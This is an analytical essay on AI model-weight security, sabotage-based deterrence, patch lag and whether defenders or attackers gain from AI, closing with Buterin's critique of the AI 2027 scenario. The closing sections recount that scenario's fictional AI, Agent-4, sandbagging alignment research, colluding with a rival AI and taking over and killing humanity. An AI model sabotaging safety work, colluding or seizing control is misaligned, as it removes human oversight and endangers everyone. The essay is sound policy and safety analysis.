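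Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang added to this problem by arguing that spying on a rival's AI project is easy, because one zero-day in a phone or in Slack, the workplace messaging program, can be enough. If so, a terrorist group with a good AI hacking tool might read the same messages. The messages would mostly reveal techniques, which are of little use to a group without thousands of chips. But they might also reveal who can access the weights and whom to bribe, so easy spying would reduce *S* somewhat.

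Chip controls are a weak second line of defense if the weights leak. In 2025, sixteen H100s, enough to hold a compressed copy of a model roughly the size of GPT-4, cost about half the budget of an OC3 operation. Controls can keep a terrorist group from training a leading model, and perhaps from running thousands of copies of a stolen one, but they can't reliably keep it from running a single copy.

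### Copying the weights or stopping the machines

The ordering is stricter than the plan needs, because it treats stealing weights and disabling a data center as one contest. A thief has to get in, find the file, and get terabytes out without being stopped. A saboteur doesn't have to get anything out, and may not have to get in. He can attack the power station down the road. The two kinds of attack therefore call for different defenses:

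| Measure | Against copying weights | Against disabling the project |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting how much data can leave | Helps a great deal | No effect |
| Searching everyone who leaves | Helps | Little effect, since a saboteur takes nothing out |
| Giving fewer people access | Helps | Helps against insiders and hackers, but not missiles |
| Keeping copies of the weights at other sites | Harms, because thieves have more places to try | Helps, because training can resume elsewhere |
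| Backup power, or a data center underground | Little effect | Helps |

A developer could take the first two measures but not the last two, and end up with weights that are hard to steal in a data center that is easy to disable. Upload limits suit the plan well because they make it harder for both terrorists and superpowers to copy the weights, but leave a superpower's options for sabotage almost untouched. Deterrence could then survive even if the weights were too secure for the superpower to steal, provided that it doesn't rely on theft.

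#### Patch lag

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect AI to favor attackers over defenders of critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems, partly because of patch lag, the delay between a fix's release and its installation. The operator of a power station may be unable to shut it down for an update, or may depend on old equipment that its maker no longer supports. In the meantime, attackers can study the fix to learn what flaw it repairs. This expected advantage for attackers is one reason they reject a hands-off strategy, under which developers could release any model they liked.

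The effect is simple to estimate. If people discover *f* flaws a year in a system, and the operator takes *L* years to install each fix, then on average the number of known but unrepaired flaws is

*f* × *L*

If four flaws are discovered a year and the operator takes six months to install each fix, two are open at any time. If AI raises the rate of discovery to 40 a year, 20 are open, even if defenders find every one. The operator would have to install fixes within about 18 days to get back to two. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which defenders eventually benefit from finding nearly all the flaws, assumes that a flaw is harmless once a defender has found it, but that is false for infrastructure whose operators are slow to install fixes.

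Patch lag supports the distinction between the two targets. An AI company can update the servers that hold its weights within days, or cut them off from the internet, but it depends on a power grid that it doesn't own and that changes slowly. An author can therefore consistently expect AI to make power supplies more vulnerable and well-run companies to keep their weights secure. But a terrorist group could attack the same power supplies. A blackout at a leading data center would be a nuisance in itself, but the government might think that a superpower had caused it. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage deters a project whoever the saboteur is. That is true of deterrence, but a government deciding whether to retaliate still needs to know who was responsible.

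#### How much delay sabotage buys

Developers regularly save their progress during training, so a power cut delays them by the length of the outage plus the time needed to redo a little work. If an attacker can take a data center offline for one week in every month, a training run that should last 90 days lasts about 117. To stretch the run to a year, the attacker would have to keep the data center offline for more than three weeks a month, and the developer would respond by moving the run or guarding the power supply. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney also doubted that cyberattacks alone would stop AI development, because a company can rebuild a data center or move the training elsewhere, and future methods might not need one large site. Stuxnet also suggests that cyberattacks have modest effects, since Slayton estimates that it set Iran's nuclear program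 back by less than three months.

Secretly corrupting a training run could do much more damage. If the developer noticed only at the end, it would lose all 90 days and might blame its own methods. But the hackers would need access to the training system, which is probably also where the weights are. The measures that keep terrorists and bribed insiders away from the weights, such as several layers of defense and fewer people with access, therefore also obstruct a foreign agency trying to tamper with the run.

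SL4 might strike the right balance, since it should stop most operations up to OC4 but not the few top-priority operations that the strongest states can mount each year. Those few might be enough to stop one project but not five. If a developer reached SL5, a rival who wanted to stop it could no longer do so quietly and would have to attack its power supply or launch missiles. Better security could therefore make a conflict more severe. Hendrycks and his coauthors accordingly advise states not to harden their AI projects against sabotage in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation, which is nearly the opposite of what Nevo and the SL5 Task Force want for protecting weights.

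### When the superpower steals the weights

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also list stealing the weights among the ways a rival state might respond to a dangerous project. Wildeford and Delaney cited such theft as an objection. They thought China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, so it could stay competitive even if its own industry fell behind. If a rival can copy a superintelligence, building one may not lead to world domination, and in that case the rival has less reason to sabotage the project.

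A reader who defended the strategy in the comments on their essay saw no conflict. The reader argued that a state is endangered by the gap between its own AI and its rival's, and that stealing the weights narrows this gap, so theft is "arguably a type of maiming attack". Theft is also an attractive step on the escalation ladder because it breaks nothing and kills nobody. Hendrycks and Khoja gave another reason to leave it available. They suggested that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. On that view, weights that no state could steal would make war more likely.

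The two halves of the strategy nevertheless conflict most over theft. Once a second state holds the weights, terrorists can try to steal them from either. If each state with a copy ran a 5 percent risk per year of losing it to terrorists, the chance of at least one leak over ten years would be 40 percent with one holder, 64 percent with two and 92 percent with five. The plan thus needs every state capable of stealing the weights to guard them well afterward. States share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, but that doesn't guarantee they can do it. A state with a weak AI industry has the most reason to steal a model and may also have the least experience protecting one.

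Theft also does little about loss of control. A government that fears its rival's AI will escape human control would, by stealing the weights, gain a dangerous system of its own and leave the original running. One theft also soon loses its value if AI improves quickly. The commenter pointed out that during an intelligence recursion, a lead of a few months could become a large gap in capability. The government would have to steal repeatedly, and upload limits would hinder it each time. A superpower that wants deterrence to last would do better to plan on disabling a rival's project than on copying it.

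### Would the threat deter anyone?

Even if a state can sabotage its rival's project, the rival may race anyway. Wildeford and Delaney compared MAIM with the conditions they think make MAD work. A nuclear launch crosses a clear line, other states can see it coming, and retaliation almost certainly succeeds. AI development is gradual, so no single step may alarm a government enough to attack, and a state might hide its progress. They also thought leaders might not be confident enough that superintelligence was coming to risk war over it.

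Hendrycks and Khoja replied that an intelligence recursion is a usable line, because a huge fleet of AI systems designing their successors differs in kind from researchers using AI tools. They added that deterrence doesn't require precise lines. American generals have said they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and no one seems to have tested where the limit is. But a state has to detect a recursion before it can respond, and it can't do that by satellite, because the chips in a data center draw power whether they are doing research or answering customers. The state needs a spy, a hacked network or inspectors inside, and spying and hacking get harder as the rival improves its security.

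*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes this difficulty its central objection, arguing that deterrence depends on watching a rival's progress and that its proponents underestimate how hard that is. Hendrycks, who is the magazine's editor-in-chief, and Khoja accepted that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but argued that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They hope the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections, which would then make the threat more precise. Their reply is a fair defense of MAIM against doing nothing, but it doesn't show that, before inspections exist, states will know when to act.

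Abecassis, of MIRI, doubted that rivals would have time to respond. As Hendrycks and Khoja summarized his view, a recursion might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks. They answered that most projections are of months to years, and that states could otherwise agree on an earlier line. Sophisticated cyberattacks take months to prepare, so a state that planned to sabotage a rival by hacking would have to prepare its attack, and keep its access to the rival's systems, well before it knew whether it would need them.

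#### What a racer has to lose

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned whether the threat of sabotage gives a state much incentive to stop an AI project voluntarily. They argued that the state would be about as badly off either way, since it would lose the project. Abecassis similarly thought that sabotage would not harm a determined rival enough to deter it.

Their objection is easy to put in numbers. Let *V* be what a state gains by winning the race, compared with stopping, *q* the chance that rivals sabotage it successfully, and *L* what it loses in that case beyond the project. Racing is worth

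(1 − *q*) × *V* − *q* × *L*

and stopping is worth nothing. If *L* is zero, racing is better at any *q* below 1. A state is deterred only if *L* is greater than *V* × (1 − *q*) / *q*. With a 90 percent chance of sabotage, the extra loss must exceed a ninth of the prize, and with a 50 percent chance it must exceed the whole prize. The prize here might be world domination, so sabotage has to be very reliable or very painful.

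Some extra loss is certain, because a state that races and fails has wasted billions of dollars. Hendrycks and Khoja added that a state that expects sabotage must spend money on hardening that it could have spent on research, and that a state that refuses to negotiate gives its rivals grounds for stronger measures. They also lowered the standard, arguing that MAIM is useful if it merely slows a race and steers states away from the riskiest methods, which is more plausible than the claim that it deters them from racing. This lower standard makes protecting model weights more important, because a slowed race still produces models that terrorists would want.

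#### Who deters whom

A state that sabotages a rival's AI projects also risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney noted that the United States said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, in which case their threat to sabotage American projects wouldn't be credible. The review also gives American planners reason to expect that their country's projects are safer from sabotage than China's, which would make the deterrence less mutual than its name suggests.

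They described an alternative in which the United States would harden its AI projects, conceal its progress and promise massive retaliation for any sabotage. They called it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed lines. Its advantage is that it needs only one cyber assumption, since strong defenses would protect both the weights from terrorists and the project from China. Its drawback is that China would see a rival approaching superintelligence and have no limited way to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja argued that a hardened, secretive race would invite panic and uncontrolled escalation.

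### Building projects that survive an attack

RAND researchers have since developed a third approach. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposed mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) focus on resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack, which would make an attack less tempting and let American progress continue. They draw on the strategic developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The usual example is submarines, which an enemy couldn't destroy in a surprise attack, so neither side had to launch its missiles early for fear of losing them.

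The comparison with submarines holds for only part of the problem. A state whose AI project could survive sabotage would have less reason to hurry or to strike first. A surviving submarine can punish an attacker, but a surviving data center can't prevent a rival from reaching superintelligence sooner. The strategy works best if leaders come to believe they could tolerate being second, and a race is dangerous mainly because they expect that they couldn't.

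Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want AI projects to remain easy to disable so that MAIM can work, whereas Frelinger and Mueller want them to be resilient. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy therefore fits more naturally with keeping weights safe, because careful access control helps prevent both sabotage and theft. Spare capacity is the exception, because a project that can resume at another site needs a copy of the weights there, or a fast way to send them, and each additional site gives thieves another target.

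## Can defenders be expected to win while states are expected to steal the weights?

Frelinger and Mueller want American AI projects to survive an attack. More optimistic writers argue that as AI improves, defenders such as hospitals, banks and software companies will find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. If they are right, thieves should be unlikely to steal a leading model's weights, since an AI company has better AI, more money and more to lose than almost any other defender. Yet many people fear that China will steal the weights, including some of these optimists.

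### Who believes both

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is an obvious person to check for this conflict because he has written about both cyber defense and China. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, he expected AI-led attacks to become a serious and unprecedented threat to computers around the world. He worried about them less than about biological weapons, partly because he saw "at least some hope" that cyber defense could keep up with attack, or even outpace it, with proper investment. He later wrote that sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer in the world. He addressed the apparent tension in a footnote, explaining that attack and defense may be balanced as technologies, but if one country has the most powerful AI, the others won't be able to defend themselves.

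Amodei doesn't predict that states will steal model weights. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, he proposed, as a precaution, requiring AI companies to protect their weights and work with the government against "major threat actors". His 2025 essay on export controls was about chips. He came closest to predicting theft in a public interview in March 2025, when he said that spies were surely trying to steal techniques worth $100 million and might be succeeding. He therefore hopes that defenders will win, but holds only a weaker version of the fear that states will steal the weights.

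Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, fears that states will steal the weights but never claims that defenders in general will win. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and warned that they were not on track to keep their weights safe even from North Korea. In another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he expected superhuman hacking that could shut down the armed forces of countries without superintelligence. He does think the weights could be protected at great expense. He cited a security expert who estimated that if China made stealing them its top priority, it could probably succeed even after a crash effort by private industry to protect them. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the odds down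 to single digits.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, held both beliefs. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a public letter from July 2024, he wrote that America's adversaries were skilled at espionage, that a model small enough for a thumb drive was relatively easy to steal, and that most technology companies were far from being able to make it harder. He also expected that if everyone had models of similar quality, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen held similar views. In a 2023 essay he urged governments to use AI to strengthen society's defenses, and Aschenbrenner quotes him as assuming that all American AI labs were "fully penetrated" and that China was downloading their research and code every night.

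These two beliefs conflict only if they describe the same contest. People who hold both may have in mind different dates, attackers, ways of getting in, or consequences.

### Dangerous years before safe ones

Someone can consistently expect thieves to succeed in 2027 and defenders to win by 2035. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, more effort on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later, which is the pattern this position depends on.

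There is good evidence for the dangerous years. An article in Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, examined a hacking campaign whose operators used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code for reconnaissance, exploitation and data analysis, at a pace no human team could match. Their other tools were fairly unsophisticated and freely available, so Russian criminals or North Korean cryptocurrency thieves could run similar campaigns. The article concluded that defenders weren't prepared.

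When Aschenbrenner wrote, AI companies weren't prepared to protect their weights from states. Google DeepMind had published a scale from 0 to 4 for the security of its weights and placed itself at 0. On his reading, a company would need a level of about 1.5 to stop well-resourced terrorists and criminals, 3 to stop North Korea, and 4 to have a chance against a priority operation by the strongest states. He thought that building enough security would probably take many years because it needs new hardware and differently designed data centers.

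There is less evidence for the safe years, which Amodei says depend on investment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that tools that find software flaws for defenders may also help attackers, so defensive research can shift the balance in attackers' favor.

Even if defenders eventually win, they may do so too late to protect the weights that matter most. Aschenbrenner thought stealing GPT-4 would do little for China. He most feared that a rival would steal an AI that can do AI research just before such systems begin to improve themselves, because the rival could then use it to build every later model. An author who expects states to steal weights now and defenders to win later therefore has to argue that companies will be able to stop the strongest states before training such a model, not just eventually.

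### Ordinary attackers and a determined state

People who say that defenders will win usually have in mind ordinary organizations facing ordinary attackers, whereas weight theft pits a top intelligence agency against a handful of companies. In RAND's attacker classes, the strongest state can spend a thousand times as much on one operation as a criminal syndicate can. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thought it very unlikely that weak attackers would gain enough from AI to steal a lab's weights unless the balance came to favor attackers heavily, and even then he would worry more about states. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including former hackers with experience of state campaigns, and judged that China and other powers had probably already penetrated the leading labs.

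A state can also choose its target. Suppose five companies have models of about equal quality, and each has a 90 percent chance of defeating a state's attempt at theft. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41 percent. The state would have a good chance of getting a model even though defenders would win 90 percent of the contests. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that a company's security level still matters if it can't stop the strongest state, because it determines how many weaker attackers could also get in.

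AI may make ordinary defenders less safe. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, pointed out that defenders have long relied on a shortage of skilled attackers, who could afford to tailor attacks only to valuable victims. As an invented example, suppose a tailored attack costs $20,000 and works one time in ten. Against a small firm with $50,000 to steal, the attacker would gain $5,000 on average, for a net loss of $15,000. If an AI agent could mount the attack for $20, the attack would be profitable even if it worked only one time in a thousand, since the average gain would be $50. Firms that were once not worth attacking could therefore become targets. This is a reason to doubt the optimism about ordinary defenders, and it makes theft by a state no less likely.

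Amodei writes in his footnote that defense can keep up with attack only if the defender has comparably powerful AI. On that view, American hospitals and companies are safe from Chinese hackers as long as American AI is at least as good as China's. But if China stole the weights, it would have the same AI. Anyone who expects defenders to win because they have the better model can't also expect attackers to steal it, unless defenders have some other advantage.

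The defenders' most likely advantage after a theft is chips. A country with ten times as many chips as the thief can run ten copies of a model for every one the thief runs. Zuckerberg made a similar argument about governments and criminals, and Amodei wants democracies to deny China both chips and the machines that make them. But Amodei thinks this could slow China for only a few years, because China will eventually build its own. Aschenbrenner was less hopeful in 2024. He estimated that Huawei's AI chip cost only two to three times as much as an equivalent Nvidia chip for the same performance. He also thought China might well outbuild the United States in electricity for data centers, because it had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. The distinction between ordinary attackers and determined states is sound, but ordinary defenders are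 still at risk if a state uses the stolen weights against them.

### Bribes don't need a software flaw

Using AI to find every software flaw would not stop a state from bribing an engineer or threatening the engineer's family. An author can therefore expect software to become secure and still expect states to steal the weights.

Aschenbrenner described the indictment of an engineer at Google, which he thought probably had the best security of any AI company. According to the indictment, the engineer copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. Aschenbrenner thought investigators caught him only because he was careless afterward, for example by starting companies in China.

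The case is better evidence about techniques than about weights. Weights take up several terabytes, too much to paste into a notes program. A company can also require several people to approve any use of them, and Aschenbrenner recommended this along with security clearances, constant monitoring and tests of employees' integrity. He thought a lab could protect even its techniques, because only a few dozen people there need to know the details of a given breakthrough. His example was trading firms, which keep their secrets even though an employee could destroy a firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor.

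Banks and hospitals also employ people whom criminals can bribe, so an author who distinguishes between software and staff has to explain why bribery would defeat an AI company but not the other defenders she expects to win. The difference is probably the size of the bribe. A criminal won't pay a fortune for a hospital's records, but Aschenbrenner imagined a Chinese lab offering $100 million to anyone who knew an American lab's secrets. The distinction between software and staff therefore adds little without the one between ordinary attackers and states.

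### Thefts that nobody can undo

Suppose a bank and an AI company each face a 1 percent chance of a serious breach every month. If *p* is the monthly chance and the months are independent, the chance of at least one breach in *n* months is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* at 1 percent, this comes to about 21 percent over two years for both the bank and the AI company. After a breach, the bank can reverse transfers, restore its records from backups, replace customers' cards and pay for the damage. If each breach costs it $10 million, its expected loss is about $2.4 million, which it can budget or insure for. The AI company can fix the vulnerability, but the thief still has the weights.

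| Monthly chance of theft | Over one year | Over two years | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| 0.5% | 6% | 11% | 26% |
| 1% | 11% | 21% | 45% |
| 3% | 31% | 52% | 84% |

The bank could tolerate a monthly chance of 1 percent indefinitely. The AI company would have to bring the monthly chance down to about 0.2 percent to keep its risk over two years below 5 percent. At 1 percent, both could be good defenders by the usual standards, but the AI company's defense would be inadequate.

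The same arithmetic applies to bribery and to the timing of defensive improvements. Suppose thieves have a 3 percent chance of stealing the weights each month for two years, and defenders then cut it to 0.2 percent for eight years. The chance of theft is 52 percent after the first two years and 60 percent by the end of the decade, so the weights have probably been stolen even though defenders did very well for eight years out of ten. Or suppose software flaws and bribery each give thieves a 1 percent chance per month, for a total risk of 38 percent over two years. If AI makes the flaws ten times harder to exploit, the risk falls only to 23 percent, because bribery works as well as before.

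The table assumes that each month's risk of theft is independent, but in practice it depends on what happened in earlier months. A company that catches one attempt usually improves its security, while an intruder who stays hidden raises the risk for the next month. The table also assumes that only one company holds the weights.

Some losses outside AI are permanent too. Hackers once took 22 million security clearance files from the American government, and nobody can make those secret again. Stolen weights, though, soon lose their value to a state racing to build the strongest AI. A terrorist might still gain a lot from them, because a model that can explain how to make a pathogen can still explain it two years later. So the fact that theft can't be undone matters more to people who fear terrorists than to people who fear losing a race.

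The harm from a stolen model may also lie outside cyberspace. Amodei expects defenders to have a harder time in biology, because a pathogen spreads by itself, while detection, vaccines and treatment require people to organize quickly on a large scale. Anthropic uses separate programs called classifiers to block answers that would help someone make biological weapons, and these account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of its models. A thief who runs the weights on their own machines can leave the classifiers out. Someone can therefore believe both that AI will make software safe and that a single theft would be a disaster. This is the best-supported reason for treating an AI company differently from a bank. But it makes theft more harmful, not more likely, so an author who predicts theft still needs the evidence about states and their methods.

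### Publishing the weights

Some people who expect defenders to win reject secrecy altogether. They want American companies to be free to publish their models' weights and also want the United States to beat China in AI.

Zuckerberg's 2024 letter gives the most developed reasons. He thought China could steal closed models, so keeping them closed would leave the best AI to a few large companies and America's adversaries, while startups, universities and small businesses went without. He expected open models to be safer because more people could examine them, and he thought the United States was more likely to lead if its companies built a large community of developers around their models. The companies could also work closely with the government and its allies to let them benefit first from each advance. Andreessen's 2023 essay similarly called for no regulatory barriers to open models and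 for American AI to dominate the world, eventually including China.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang criticized a more extreme version, the hands-off strategy, as neither credible nor coherent for national security. Its supporters also oppose mandatory safety tests and export controls on chips. They argue that China or criminals obtaining the models would do no harm, because AI favors defenders.

Whether the hands-off strategy is incoherent depends on what its supporters mean by winning. If they mean that the United States should have AI that China lacks, publishing the weights immediately defeats that purpose. The United States might keep an advantage in chips, but the strategy includes selling those to China too. If winning means that companies around the world build their products on American models, publishing the weights helps. That version is consistent, but its goal is market share, so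 its supporters can't also argue for speed by saying that a Chinese lead would be a military catastrophe. If AI favors defenders so much that China can safely have America's best model, it is hard to see why China's own best model would be so dangerous.

Zuckerberg's argument from theft is more persuasive, but only about China. If Chinese spies are almost certain to get the weights, secrecy achieves little against them. If they have a 1 percent chance per month, secrecy has a 79 percent chance of keeping the weights from them for two years, whereas publishing gives them the weights immediately. Secrecy makes a bigger difference against attackers who couldn't steal a model themselves. A theft by China gives the weights to one more government, which has its own reasons to keep them from terrorists, whereas anyone can download published weights.

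The case for publishing therefore depends on defenders beating every attacker in every field where the model could do serious harm. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* quoted Hendrycks as doubting that defenders can protect power plants and water systems, because these are slow to be patched. He thought models like Mythos make it much easier for non-state attackers to take such systems down. Vitalik Buterin hopes that defensive technology will make software secure, but secure software would not protect anyone from a pathogen.

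Zhuo and colleagues agreed that a developer's safeguards fail against attackers who control open weights. But they also expected some attackers to develop offensive abilities on their own, so they didn't conclude that companies should keep weights secret. They thought attacks by AI agents were inevitable and wanted defenders to develop offensive skills. Their argument supports giving defenders better tools, but not giving attackers the same tools on the same day. Zuckerberg became more cautious, writing in July 2025 that Meta would need to be careful about which models it chose to publish.

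### Doing without secrecy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are also confident in defenders but don't combine that confidence with a plan that depends on secrecy or a race. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which took decades to change society, and didn't expect AI to escape human control.

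They placed the main defenses against misuse outside the AI model. An email program can filter out a phishing message whether a person or an AI wrote it, and a company can use AI to find flaws in its own software before attackers do. They rejected nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful models, such as export controls, licences for developers and bans on publishing weights. They argued that governments couldn't enforce such limits for long, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, and that a society relying on those limits would have a single point of failure. They preferred resilience, meaning preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it, whoever has the models.

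The two beliefs don't conflict in this position. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that a state might steal an American model because they expect defenders to cope with attackers who have such models. They also don't think a small lead in AI would decide the fate of nations, so they don't need secrecy to preserve one. Their view is more consistent than the hands-off strategy because it drops the race, which conflicts with publishing.

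Narayanan and Kapoor's plan depends on defenses that often don't exist yet. Amodei cited an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. No federal rule required them to screen their orders. Such a rule would be a defense outside the model, the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Amodei supports one, but as a complement to safeguards on AI, not a substitute. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote before Anthropic announced Mythos, which in Amodei's words "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". Their plan doesn't include secret weights as a fallback if they are wrong about some weapon.

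A cautious government might try to build up society's defenses while keeping the most dangerous weights secret. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that these policies conflict, because limiting who can have powerful models makes everyone depend on a few developers, and a mistake by one of them would then affect many people.

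## Can attack become superhuman while defense stays ordinary?

Narayanan and Kapoor count on hospitals, power companies and governments to strengthen their defenses as AI improves. In the darker of the two endings of *AI 2027*, these defenses don't improve enough, and an AI kills almost everyone. Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum founder, argued in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that this ending clashes with the rest of the scenario, because the technology that makes the AI so dangerous should also make everyone else much harder to kill.

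### How the scenario ends

The story splits in autumn 2027, after OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. When they add random noise to copies of the model, the copies get better at some of the research meant to keep AI under control, as if Agent-4 had been using its intelligence to sabotage that work. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts it down, the American AI projects merge, and people stay in control.

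In the race ending, a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, with China's DeepCent only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor that shares its goals. By 2030 an AI called Consensus-1 controls the world and is covering the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it decides the remaining humans are in the way. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread unnoticed, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

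### Buterin's objection

Buterin expects superhuman AI later than 2027, but he accepted the date for the sake of argument. His objection runs roughly as follows:

1. By 2030 the leading AI has enormous economic and destructive power.
2. By 2029, in the same scenario, medicine can cure cancer and even aging, and people can upload their minds to computers.
3. Technology that advanced would let people outside the leading AI project build far better defenses.
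4. In the scenario, their defenses hardly improve.
5. The scenario is therefore inconsistent, and the AI's easy victory is implausible.

For disease, Buterin supported the third premise with technologies already in development. He guessed that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant testing and quarantine by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut it 18-fold. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so each patient would then infect at most one other person, and the outbreak would stop growing. But if tests don't recognize a new pathogen, the reduction is only sixfold, and each measles patient would still infect two or three people. To avoid this problem, he relied on sensors that read the genetic code of unfamiliar viruses. He also expected technology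 by 2030 to be much better than his figures assume.

He made a similar argument about computers. The scenario's infographic has "100M Wildly Superintelligent copies thinking at 2400x human speed". That is as much thinking as 240 billion people, or 30 times the world's population, could do working around the clock. He argued that if that many copies can't produce code without serious flaws, superintelligence is much weaker than the scenario depicts. If they can, the systems that keep people alive need not be open to hackers.

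This is a good argument about what superintelligence could do, but it doesn't show whom superintelligence would do it for. The copies might be able to write perfectly secure software for every hospital in the world and still write it only for themselves. Buterin partly acknowledged this when he said his defenses work only if Consensus-1 doesn't control all the local authorities that provide physical security, can't hack everyone's defenses at once, and doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He thought the first condition depends on choices governments make over the next few years. He argued separately for the other two, which he said pessimists treat as hopeless.

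### Why he expects security to favor defenders

Buterin granted that a superintelligent bug finder would be devastating if only attackers had it. But if everyone has one, he argued, a developer can run it on each new version of a program and fix what it finds before release. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, the defender then finds all *N* flaws and leaves the attacker none. Buterin's evidence was a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, but the figures came from an AI-compiled survey and assumed top-quality security techniques, which most software doesn't get.

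#### Formal verification

Formal verification offers a stronger guarantee than a search for bugs. The developer writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. A person or an AI then writes a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification for every possible input, and a checking program rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

Buterin (2026), in *Vitalik: What is the key to the next phase of Ethereum?*, explained the idea with the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Every third number is even. Checking the first million numbers would not prove that this pattern continues, but a short argument does. After an odd, an odd and an even number, the next is odd plus even, which is odd. The one after that is even plus odd, which is also odd, and the third is odd plus odd, which is even. The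 same three steps then repeat, so the pattern continues forever.

If a proof like this covers a program, even a cleverer attacker can't find an input that breaks the proven property, because none exists. The upload limits that protect model weights are similar in this respect. The defender needs a correct proof of the right statement, not an AI as good as the attacker's.

Machine-checked proofs are nearly 60 years old, but few programmers used them because writing them was tedious. AI can now do much of that work. *The Final Form of Software Development*, on the blog of the security company zkSecurity, describes a programmer approving new proofs on a phone and making 200 to 600 code changes a day. Buterin suggested having AI write a very fast program that no human could easily read, along with a slow, readable one, and then prove that both always give the same answer. People would only have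 to understand the readable version.

#### The flaws that remain

Buterin expected two kinds of flaws to survive even if developers were superintelligent. Some would arise because people's intentions are complicated, so a program could meet its specification without doing what anyone wanted. Others would remain in software that matters less for security, because developers would use AI to write more code rather than better code. He thought neither kind would let an attacker take over "the thing keeping us alive".

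In 2026 he was more specific about how proofs fail, and collected several cases:

| Verified software | What went wrong | What the proof left out |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert, a program that translates C code into machine instructions (2011) | It produced instructions containing numbers too large for them | The size limit on those numbers |
| A variant of CompCert (2022) | It printed the instruction "and" in place of "nand", its opposite | The step that prints instructions |
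| A cryptography library in the libcrux collection (2025) | It produced different keys and signatures on different machines | The code for some types of processors |

In each case the proof was sound, but the software depended on something the proof didn't cover. A proof may also not cover the hardware the software runs on. An attacker a few meters away who records a chip's electrical signals during hundreds of thousands of encryptions may be able to work out its secret key, even if the encryption program is flawless.

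His answer was to divide software into a small "secure core", such as part of an operating system, and less trusted programs around it. Developers would prove the core correct and keep it as small as possible. The other programs would run in sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach, so a flaw in one of them wouldn't expose everything else. Sandboxes can have flaws too. In October 2026 the company Runtime Verification reported a way around a sandbox filter in Linux. Its engineers had found it by writing down exactly what the filter should see, and Linux developers accepted a fix within a day. This is one example from a company that sells such checks, but it suggests both that the core needs proofs and that writing a specification can reveal flaws before attackers find them.

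Buterin called AI's skill at finding bugs a serious but temporary problem, after which defenders would be better off than before. When he announced the 2026 essay, EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future* quoted him as having "a much more optimistic take" than people who think secure code will become impossible. But he also expected AI to produce a lot of careless code by default, so the improvement depends on how developers use their new productivity. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, quoted his advice to "take half the gains in speed, and half the gains in security", though a developer racing a competitor may take them all in speed.

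### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo saw no contradiction in his scenario. He imagined that during 2028 the leading AI companies, with help from their AIs, buy up, merge with or crush their competitors. Amazing technologies, including a cure for cancer, appear in 2028 and 2029, but almost all of them come from the AIs of OpenBrain and DeepCent. These AIs are willing to betray humanity and can make a deal with each other, and they plan to kill the people who receive their technologies.

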